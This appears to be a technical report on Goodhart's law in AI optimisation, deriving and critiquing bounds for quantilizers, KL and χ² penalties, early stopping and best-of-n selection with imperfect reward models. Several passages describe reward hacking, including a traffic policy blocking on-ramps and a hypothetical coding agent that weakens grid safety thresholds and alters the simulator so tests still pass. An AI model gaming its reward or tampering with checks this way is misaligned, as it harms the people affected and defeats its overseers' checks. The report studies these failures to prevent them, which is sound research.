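If a proxy correlates positively with the true value, weak enough selection on it is certain to help on average. How much selection is safe depends on what else the chooser knows. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.8 and no other information, the guarantee holds only if the chooser keeps at least about the top 11%. Developers of language models usually limit selection by limiting KL divergence. A KL limit gives a much stronger guarantee if the errors are sub-Gaussian, but no guarantee if they are heavy-tailed.

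### Selection as a change of distribution

Let w be an option's probability after selection divided by its probability in the base distribution. If the chooser keeps the top tenth, w is 10 for the options kept and 0 for the rest. The average of w over the base distribution is always 1. The average of any quantity after selection equals the base-distribution average of w times that quantity.

The χ² divergence is the variance of w over the base distribution, and the KL divergence is the average of ln w among the selected options. Keeping the top fraction α gives a χ² of 1/α − 1 and a KL of ln(1/α) nats. The top tenth therefore has a χ² of 9 and a KL of 2.3 nats, and the top thousandth has a χ² of 999 and a KL of 6.9 nats. The χ² divergence grows much faster because it squares w, which makes it far more sensitive to options that selection has made many times more likely.

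### What correlation alone guarantees

Rescale U and V so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the base distribution, and let m be the average score after selection. Then, whatever the shape of the errors,

average V after selection ≥ ρm − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − m²)

The proof has four steps (own derivation):

1. Write V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²)·R. The remainder R has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with U. Without joint normality it can still depend on U, for instance by dropping sharply at high scores.
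2. After selection, V averages ρm + √(1 − ρ²)·r, where r is the average of R among the selected options.
3. In terms of the base distribution, r is the average of (w − 1 − mU)·R. Subtracting 1 and mU changes nothing, because R averages zero and is uncorrelated with U.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is no larger in size than the root mean square of w − 1 − mU times that of R. The root mean square of R is 1. The mean square of w − 1 − mU is χ² − m², because the base average of (w − 1)U is m. So r is at least −√(χ² − m²).

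The term ρm is the Gaussian forecast, and the other term is the most that can go wrong. For normally distributed scores, the two compare as follows, in standard deviations of V (own arithmetic):

| Fraction kept | Guarantee at ρ = 0.8 | If all is Gaussian | Guarantee at ρ = 0.95 | If all is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Quarter | 0.31 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.21 |
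| Tenth | −0.06 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1.67 |
| Hundredth | −3.62 | 2.13 | −0.46 | 2.53 |

At ρ = 0.8, the guarantee peaks at 0.33 for about the top third. At ρ = 0.95, it peaks at 0.92 for the top 13% and turns negative at about the top 1.5%.

No better bound is possible from ρ, m and χ² alone, because for every threshold there is a true value that meets the bound exactly. For the top tenth at ρ = 0.8, that true value rises steadily with the score up to the threshold, drops there by about 2.5 standard deviations, and then rises again. This worst case is contrived, because the drop has to fall exactly at the chooser's threshold, but someone who knows only the correlation can't rule it out.

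A chooser who knows the correlation can do better than a threshold by multiplying each option's base probability by 1 + cU. The average true value then rises by exactly cρ, because the base average of (1 + cU)·V is cρ. The only restriction is that 1 + cU must never be negative. If no score is more than two standard deviations below average, c can be 0.5, and at ρ = 0.8 the gain is 0.4 for errors of any shape (own derivation).

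### A penalty based on the correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, published a similar bound for AI systems that take many actions in sequence. They compare a trained policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, with a trusted base policy. Their "options" are the situations and actions that a policy encounters. In the notation used here, their bound is

average V after selection ≥ (m − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ

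This bound is never higher than the one above and is usually a little lower. It gives 0.25 instead of 0.28 for the top half at ρ = 0.8, and 0.86 instead of 0.91 for the top tenth at ρ = 0.95. Both bounds reach zero when m = √(1 − ρ²)·√χ², so they guarantee an improvement in the same cases (own derivation).

A designer who knows ρ can calculate the bound without observing the true value. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose training a policy to maximise its proxy reward minus σ_U·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ². They also prove that this objective can be too conservative. For any ρ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a setting where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy raises the bound above zero. The method also rules out any policy that does something the base policy never does, because χ² is then infinite.

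One test of the χ² penalty uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is based on commuting time and the proxy on average speed, which correlates with it in ordinary traffic. A policy trained only on the proxy makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward, in thousands, is −2.28 under the base policy and −57.38 under this one. Adding the χ² penalty brings it to −1.15, compared with −0.93 from training on the true reward itself.

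In a simulation of insulin treatment, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. Penalising changes in the individual doses did not improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses at every step add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached, including glucose levels, cut the average loss by about a third.

The evidence that χ² works better than KL is weaker. In a language-model test, the true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. In a pandemic simulation, KL gave the best result. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer normally can't observe.

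### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the options in a trusted base distribution by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at MIRI, an AI alignment research institute. The abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market and given no reason to avoid causing a crash.

The guarantee holds because w is never more than 1/q. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. Suppose one in a million of the strategies that human traders use would cause a crash. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of those strategies then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash each time it chooses. The bound holds even if the proxy gives higher scores to strategies that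 cause crashes, and nobody has to know in advance which strategies are dangerous. Best-of-n selection has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q, because it makes no option more than n times as likely (own derivation).

Quantilizing is also the best policy for someone who knows the expected cost under the base distribution but not which options cause it. In the worst case, all the cost comes from the option whose probability has risen most. The chooser therefore has to limit w for every option, and taking the top fraction gives the highest average score under such a limit (own derivation).

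The choice of q matters for the proxy that makes a ten-point mistake on one candidate in 1,000. In the top 1%, a tenth of the candidates are misscored, exactly the maximum that the bound allows, and the average true value is 2.43. In the top 0.2%, half are misscored and the average is 1.68. In the top 0.1%, nearly all are misscored and the average is about zero (own arithmetic).

Demski and Garrabrant have this kind of failure in mind when they describe q as a knob that seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. They compare quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. But they ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected cost. They also see no reason why a quantilizer that builds or modifies other systems would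 make them quantilizers too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a system could set its own threshold as it learns.

Sampling from a quantilizer is easy when q is moderate. The chooser can draw 1,000 options and pick at random from the ten that score highest. Training a system to behave this way is harder, and a comment thread on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought describes it as an open problem. The guarantee also weakens if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it would be without quantilizing (own arithmetic), so a disaster that requires all ten steps may no longer be rare.

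### A limit on KL divergence

With sub-Gaussian errors, a limit on KL divergence also limits how much error selection can pick up. Suppose the error X averages zero over the base distribution and is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. Its average after selection is then at most σ√(2·KL) (own derivation):

1. For any positive s, the base average of exp(sX) is at least the average of exp(sX)/w among the selected options.
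2. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of that second average is at least the selected average of sX − ln w, which is s times the average selected error minus the KL divergence.
3. The sub-Gaussian condition limits the logarithm of the base average to σ²s²/2. The average selected error is therefore at most KL/s + σ²s/2.
4. Setting s = √(2·KL)/σ gives σ√(2·KL).

The earlier proof of the σ√(2 ln n) bound ended with the same expression, with ln n in place of KL. Let F be the fraction of the population that scores below a given option. If there are no ties, best-of-n makes that option n·F^(n−1) times as likely, and ln F averages −1/n for the winner. The KL divergence of best-of-n is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is less than ln n, so the average error of the pick is below σ√(2 ln n).

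Because V = U − X, subtracting the bound from the average score gives a guaranteed true value. In the running example, where ρ = 0.8 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.75, the guarantees are (own arithmetic):

| Candidates n | Guaranteed by ρ alone | Guaranteed by sub-Gaussian error | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| 100 | −1.93 | 1.12 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | −10.7 | 1.47 | 2.59 |
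| 1,000,000 | −420 | 2.28 | 3.89 |

The sub-Gaussian guarantee keeps rising with n because the scores spread out more than the errors. It holds even if the error depends on the true value. But if the highest scores come mostly from error, neither the guarantee nor the true value has to rise with n.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Options within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but nearly all the highest scores belong to the noisy options near the average. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options tends to 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the noisy options with the highest true values have a growing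 advantage over the others (own derivation). Their point still stands, since the true value stops improving.

### Why the limit fails for heavy-tailed errors

Developers often train a reward model to predict human judgements of a language model's outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. To keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model, they usually subtract from the score β times the language model's KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can't prevent such exploitation if the rewards are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original distribution.

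Suppose that an error exceeds r with probability r⁻² for r above 1. Errors between 1 million and 1.1 million then have a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. Raising this probability to 0.001 adds about 1,000 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. Giving errors near a billion a probability of 0.00001 adds about 10,000, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, a divergence of 0.02 nats could add no more than 0.2σ (own arithmetic).

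The general proof works the same way. It raises the probability of values above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so as t increases, the KL divergence tends to zero but the gain in the mean score does not.

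In the example, the relative probabilities of 99.9% of the outputs are unchanged. The average score has risen by 1,000, but the true value may not have improved at all. The χ² divergence is nearly six million, so measuring it would have revealed the change.

Kwa and colleagues prove that language models can implement such a distribution. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the right token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts. They add that penalised training won't necessarily find such a distribution, because other families of policies also score highly and the result depends on how training proceeds.

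If the true value V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps its average close to the base average, and the difference tends to zero as the KL divergence does. If V is sub-Gaussian with scale σ_V, the derivation above shows that its average changes by at most σ_V·√(2·KL) in either direction. This bound is 0.2σ_V for 0.02 nats and 3.2σ_V for 5 nats (own arithmetic). A very tight limit on KL divergence therefore prevents serious harm but also rules out much improvement.

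A KL penalty works much better if value V and error X are independent and both have light tails. The policy that maximises the average score U minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each option's base probability by exp(U/β) and rescales. Since U = V + X, this factor splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so V has the same distribution as it would with an error-free proxy and the same β (own derivation). If V has no upper limit, its average rises without limit as β falls to zero, as Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4 states. Letting β fall to zero requires tails lighter than any exponential, because otherwise the average of exp(U/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no best policy exists.

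Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the heavy-tail problem but can create another problem. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They could not observe the error, so they looked at the tail of the reward U. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, although the heavy tails of the value and the error could in principle cancel out.

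They first scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. The smaller model's rewards looked approximately normal. Starling's were heavier-tailed than normal, but an outlier made that result ambiguous. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a reward model would judge in practice. These rewards also looked approximately normal.

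Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually highly. Outputting the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Keeping the best of about 630,000 ordinary outputs would use the same KL divergence (own arithmetic) and raise the reward much more.

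These results are evidence against extremely heavy tails where Kwa and colleagues searched. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences and that a stronger search might find much higher rewards. Light-tailed errors also aren't enough for a guarantee if they depend on the true value.

### Stopping when the proxy rises too slowly

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, limit selection by stopping training early. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and earns a reward for each action. They describe a policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. A reward function is therefore a direction in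 the space of these lists, and θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90°. But no frequency can fall below zero, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to change direction. If the new direction is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, the true reward may be falling while the proxy is still rising.

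By this geometry, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its rate in the straight direction. At cos θ = 0.8, the threshold is 60% of that rate. The correlation-only bound has the same form. It guarantees an improvement when m/√χ² exceeds √(1 − ρ²), where ρ takes the place of cos θ and √χ² is the distance moved (own derivation). Karwowski and colleagues apply the test to each step, while the bound applies it to the whole move from the base distribution.

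They also give a bound on the regret. If both reward functions have length 1, the bound is D − d·cos θ, where D is the greatest distance between any two policies and d is the distance between the first policy and the last. The reasoning is that the best policy is at most D better than the starting one, and that a straight move of length d in the proxy's direction gains d·cos θ of true reward. After the path turns, the gain per unit of distance can be smaller, so the published bound can fail for longer runs (own derivation). The bound is also weak. If training starts midway between the extremes, d is at most D/2, so the bound is at least D/2 even for a perfect proxy.

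Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They generated pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to create proxies of varying accuracy. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With the rule and the correct θ, it never fell. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

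The rule suits situations where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement. It requires an upper limit on θ, which the designer might estimate from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too high, training stops sooner than necessary, and if it is too low, the result can be as bad as without the rule.

### Limiting the capability of an AI system

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain before a highly capable AI system can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and passed simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and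 then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would probably cause only minor problems.

Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

bits ≥ D(a‖b)/p

Here a is the lowest acceptable average true reward, and b is roughly what a capable system would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. D(a‖b) is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that does so with probability b. p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If most outcomes are unattainable, the proxy has to rank a great many alternatives correctly.

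With a = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte (own arithmetic). That is a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy would need millions or billions of them. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare.

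The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. Human preferences are far more regular. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but the groups are still independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, so grouping them might barely reduce the required information. They leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

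They also prove that limiting capability can help, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". The system now maximises its proxy reward minus a KL penalty for departing from policies chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that much information does better than these uninformed policies at some level of optimisation. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the uninformed policies, though equally good in expectation, sometimes differ in actual performance.

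This shows only that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of optimisation exist. It does not show whether a given proxy is suitable, how to find the level, or how large the improvement would be. However, any proxy that has a positive covariance with the true reward across the uninformed policies helps at first, because as optimisation increases from zero, the average true reward initially changes at a rate equal to that covariance (own derivation).

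Marklund and colleagues' pessimistic theorem applies to a proxy that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. They suggest letting the system ask about outcomes it is unsure of and the designer correct the proxy as problems appear. They do not determine when such corrections would prevent a catastrophe.

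## How many outputs should be sampled when the reward model is imperfect?

When a language model generates n answers and returns the one its reward model scores highest, n should be large enough to include a good answer but small enough that the top score is unlikely to come from a rare scoring error. The best n depends on how common good answers are and how large the scoring errors are, so it can vary by prompt. Several newer selection rules reduce the harm from setting n too high, but each relies on a setting or an assumption that can be wrong.

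### What a small average error leaves open

The base distribution here is the language model's answers to one prompt, and ε² is the mean-squared error of their scores. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the chosen answer's score has a mean-squared error of at most nε² and an average error of at most ε√n. If the errors were sub-Gaussian with scale ε, the limit on the average error would be ε√(2 ln n). With a thousand answers, the two limits are about 32ε and 3.7ε (own arithmetic).

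Real errors could come close to the larger limit. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in n by ε√n and scores the rest exactly, and the answers are similar enough in quality that an overrated one always scores highest. The mean squared error is then ε². A pool of n answers contains an overrated one about 63% of the time, so the chosen answer is overrated by about 0.63ε√n on average (own derivation).

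*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) calls a low average error with a high regret an "error-regret mismatch". It attributes the mismatch mainly to training, which moves a system away from the data on which its reward model was accurate. The paper also proves that a low enough expected error guarantees a low regret, but the error required depends on how rare the rarest answers are. If every answer has a probability of at least p and the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε, the model misjudges no answer by more than ε/√p, so the regret is at most 2ε/√p (own derivation). A particular answer of a few hundred words can easily have a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and guaranteeing a low regret then requires an ε below 10⁻⁵⁰.

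### Coverage

A language model's best possible answer may be too rare to find by sampling. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures regret against a comparator, which can be any distribution of good answers. The coverage coefficient C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparator to its probability under the base model, averaged over answers drawn from the comparator. C equals 1 plus the comparator's χ² divergence from the base distribution, and a larger C means poorer coverage. If good answers make up 1% of the base distribution and the comparator samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities, C is 100.

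Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret below ¼·ε√C when C is at least 16. A simple case shows where ε√C comes from (own derivation). If the base distribution is split into C equally likely groups, every answer gets the same score, and the answers in one group are better than the rest by ε√C, then the mean-squared error is ε². The scores don't show which group is better, so any method can miss it most of the time and lose nearly ε√C.

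### The regret of best-of-n

For true values and scores between 0 and R_max, Huang and colleagues show that, once n is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R_max·C·ln(R_max/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term covers the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as the comparator's answers, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the limit on the chosen answer's error. Apart from constant factors, the bound is lowest at

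n ≈ (R_max·C·ln(R_max/ε)/ε)^(2/3)

where the regret is about (R_max·C·ε²·ln(R_max/ε))^(1/3). Ignoring the logarithm, a reward model with an eighth of the error lowers this regret only to a quarter. The lower limit ε√C would fall to an eighth.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general. For any n, there is a problem with modest C where best-of-n's regret is at least about ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Knowing C and ε is therefore not enough to choose an n that always keeps regret close to ε√C.

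Best-of-n has a better guarantee when C∞, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the comparator to its probability under the base distribution, is small. The risk of missing a good answer falls exponentially with n, like exp(−n/C∞), and about C∞·ln(R_max/ε) answers are enough for a regret of about ε√(C∞·ln(R_max/ε)). But C∞ can be much larger than C. For example, if a comparator takes 99.9% of its answers from a tenth of the base distribution and 0.1% from a set with a base probability of one in a million, C is about 11 and C∞ is 1,000 (own arithmetic).

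An invented example shows the rise and fall. Suppose 1% of answers are good, with a true value and a score of 0.9. One in 10,000 is flawed, with a true value of 0 and a score of 1. All the others have a value and a score of 0. The correlation ρ is 0.99, ε is 0.01, and both C and C∞ are 100 (own arithmetic, as are all the figures for this example):

| Answers n | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|
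| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.56 |
| 460 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 |

The best n is about 460. The formula C∞·ln(R_max/ε) also gives 460, though the match is partly luck because the theorem doesn't specify a constant factor. Someone who assumed an ε of 0.001 would sample 690 answers and lose little. Misjudging how common flawed answers are can lead to a larger loss. If one answer in 1,000 were flawed, the best n would be about 240, and the pick from 460 answers would average only 0.56.

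### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-n uses one number both to search for good answers and to control how strongly it favours high scores. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. It aims to multiply each answer's base probability by

w = max(0, (U − t)/β)

where β sets the strength of selection and the cutoff t makes w average 1. These weights maximise the average score minus a χ² penalty. The algorithm has three steps:

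1. It draws n answers and calculates the cutoff t from their scores.
2. It draws up to n more and accepts each with probability w/M, where M = (R_max − t)/β is the largest possible weight.
3. It returns the first accepted answer. If it accepts none, it returns one further random answer.

A larger n brings the output closer to the intended distribution but doesn't make selection stronger. With enough answers, the regret is at most a constant times

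ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The term βC is the regret from selecting too cautiously, and ε²/β is the regret from trusting the scores too much. At β = ε/√C, all three terms equal ε√C, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Reaching this regret takes roughly R_max·√C/ε answers, up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues prove that every method needs at least about 1/ε answers.

In the example, that formula gives β = 0.001 and a cutoff of 0.80. A flawed answer gets a weight of 198, about twice the good answer's 98, but good answers are a hundred times as common, so the rule returns a good one 98% of the time. The average true value is 0.88, which is higher than best-of-n achieves at any n, and it stays at that level however many answers the model writes.

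The protection depends on β, and choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε, which the developer can't observe directly. At β = 0.00001, the rule in the example returns only flawed answers, given enough draws. At β = 0.1, it is so conservative that the average value is 0.09. Huang and colleagues guarantee a lower bound on performance that holds as n grows, but they don't guarantee that the bound is high. They add that performance can decline with n if it starts above the bound.

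### Tests on mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K (school arithmetic), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (multiple-choice questions), and MATH (harder mathematics problems). An answer's true value was 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. They generated 20,000 answers per question and drew repeated subsamples from them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unaided language model Phi-3-Mini, with best-of-n first and the pessimistic method second:

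| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the uncertainty is about one point for GSM8K and four to six for the other two tasks. Only the difference for OASST on GSM8K clearly exceeds the uncertainty. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but ran best-of-n at a fixed 8,192 answers. Tuning n as well might have eliminated the difference.

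Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because answers are marked only right or wrong. The best comparator then samples evenly from the correct answers, so C and C∞ are equal and the theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal. They expect a larger advantage when the true value also depends on the quality of the reasoning, which they leave to future work.

### Soft best-of-n

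Soft best-of-n also draws n answers but picks among them at random, choosing answer i with probability

exp(U_i/β) / Σ_j exp(U_j/β)

Soft best-of-n with temperature β becomes ordinary best-of-n as β falls to zero and a random pick when β is very large. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) show in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(n/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−R_max/β))), which never exceeds R_max/β, however large n is.

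They also bound the regret relative to the best possible answers. Let C_V be 1 divided by the base probability of the truly best answers, and C_U the same for the answers with the highest score. The bound is

E_β·(√C_U + √C_V) + R_max·√(2 ln(1 + (C_U − 1)/n)) + β·ln C_V

Here E_β is a kind of average error that gives large errors extra weight. It rises from ε to the largest error of all as β falls from infinity to zero. The bound for ordinary best-of-n uses the largest error and drops the last term. Softening therefore replaces the largest error with a smaller one, at a cost of β·ln C_V, which is worthwhile if the largest errors are rare. (The exact condition that Aminian and colleagues give compares squared errors where it should compare the errors themselves, according to this report's own derivation.)

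Unlike Huang and colleagues' bound, these two do not grow with n, because they assume more about the errors than just their mean square. For ordinary best-of-n with unlimited answers, the earlier bound of twice the largest error is at least as tight and does not require coverage (own derivation). In the invented example, the best-of-n bound is at least 110 and the soft bound at least 1.1, although the regret cannot exceed 0.9. Both bounds are therefore too loose for a developer to use in deciding when to soften the selection.

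The actual values in the example are more informative. They assume unlimited answers for the soft and pessimistic rules:

| Method | Best average true value | Settings that achieve at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.85 | n from 240 to 1,180 |
| Soft best-of-n | 0.87 | β from 0.04 to 0.13 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 0.89 | β from 0.0001 to 0.01 |

All three can do well here, but the pessimistic rule does well over a hundredfold range of β and the soft rule over only a threefold range. With exponential weights, a small change in β greatly changes how much more weight a score of 1 gets than a score of 0.9. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that exponential weights can fail to achieve the ε√C guarantee whatever the value of β.

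Aminian and colleagues tested the soft rule with the language model Olmo-2 1B on prompts from AttaQ, a dataset for probing safety weaknesses. Another language model judged the true quality of the answers. With Beaver 7B, the weaker of two reward models, quality declined at large n, and softening reduced the decline. When the reward model is accurate, there is less decline to prevent, and softening can reduce the gain in quality.

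### Adapting to the distribution of scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that the right strength of selection depends on how many answers score close to the maximum. They scale the scores to between 0 and 1 and assume that a fraction u^(1/κ) of answers score within u of the maximum. At κ = 10, about 79% of answers score above 0.9, while at κ = 0.1 only one in ten billion does (own arithmetic). They call a large κ a "heavy tail", but this is not the usual meaning of the term, and κ does not indicate whether the errors are heavy-tailed.

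Their bound combines three quantities: the error from drawing finitely many answers, plus ε times √(1 + χ²), minus the gain in average score. When high scores are rare, they find that exponential weights gain more. When high scores are common, they find that exponential weights risk too much and recommend nearly linear ones. Their method, Best-of-Tails, moves between the two using the weights

(1 + (α − 1)·U/β)^(1/(α−1))

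These weights approach exp(U/β) as α approaches 1, and equal 1 + U/β at α = 2. For each prompt, the method estimates κ from roughly the √n highest scores and sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. It then picks one of the n answers at random using these weights.

The theory supports this rule only weakly. One reason is that the bound greatly exaggerates the risk of exponential weights when high scores are common. For κ = 10 and β = 0.01, it multiplies ε by about 251, but the correct factor √(1 + χ²) is about 1.25 (own arithmetic). Most answers already score near the maximum, so exponential weights change their probabilities little.

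Second, the weights 1 + U/β lack the adjustable cutoff in Huang and colleagues' rule. They are equivalent to that rule with the rule's own β set to at least the average score (own derivation). If the average score is 0.5, the weights can at most double an answer's probability. The formula Hsu and colleagues give for the pessimistic method in their experiments is similar and also has no cutoff, which may partly explain why the method stopped improving early.

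Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. They also tested it on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, using another reward model to supply the true value. They report that Best-of-Tails reached a higher true value than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline seen with ordinary and soft best-of-n.

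Best-of-Tails assumes that the distribution of scores shows how far to trust them. But two reward models can produce identical distributions even if one is exact and the other gives its highest scores only to flawed answers. The method would select equally strongly with both. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and that several separate clusters of scores can distort it.

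### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, correct each answer's score instead of changing the selection rule. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network is less accurate on unfamiliar answers, so a large squared prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar. They subtract λ times this error from each answer's score and choose the answer with the highest corrected score.

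They prove that this kind of penalty can help in a model that represents each answer as a list of normally distributed features. The true value depends only on the familiar features. The reward model treats those correctly but also responds to unfamiliar ones. If the two groups are independent, best-of-n has the same regret as in the Gaussian case, (1 − ρ)·σ_V·e_n, which grows with n.

The pessimistic bound does not grow with n. Suppose the penalty measures the size of an answer's unfamiliar part exactly, and λ is at least the reward model's sensitivity to it:

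1. The corrected score never exceeds the true value.
2. The chosen answer's corrected score is at least as high as the best answer's. The regret is therefore at most the gap between the best answer's true value and its own corrected score.
3. Which answer is best depends only on the familiar features, so its unfamiliar part is no larger than usual. The gap averages λ times the average size of that part.

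Yu and colleagues also allow for imperfect measurement of unfamiliarity, which adds to the bound. (Their published constant is too small when there is more than one unfamiliar feature, according to this report's own derivation.)

In the running example, the value has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.75. If a single unfamiliar feature causes all the error and λ has the smallest value that the proof allows, the regret bound with the penalty is 0.60 for any n. The actual regret among a thousand answers is about 0.13, compared with 0.65 for best-of-n. But if the unfamiliar feature contributed to the true value and the scores were exact, the same penalty would raise the regret from zero to about 0.44 (own arithmetic). Using the penalty therefore requires knowing which answers are unusual and that their unusual features don't make them better.

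Yu and colleagues tested the penalty with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions, so MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, were unfamiliar ground. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
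| Score alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

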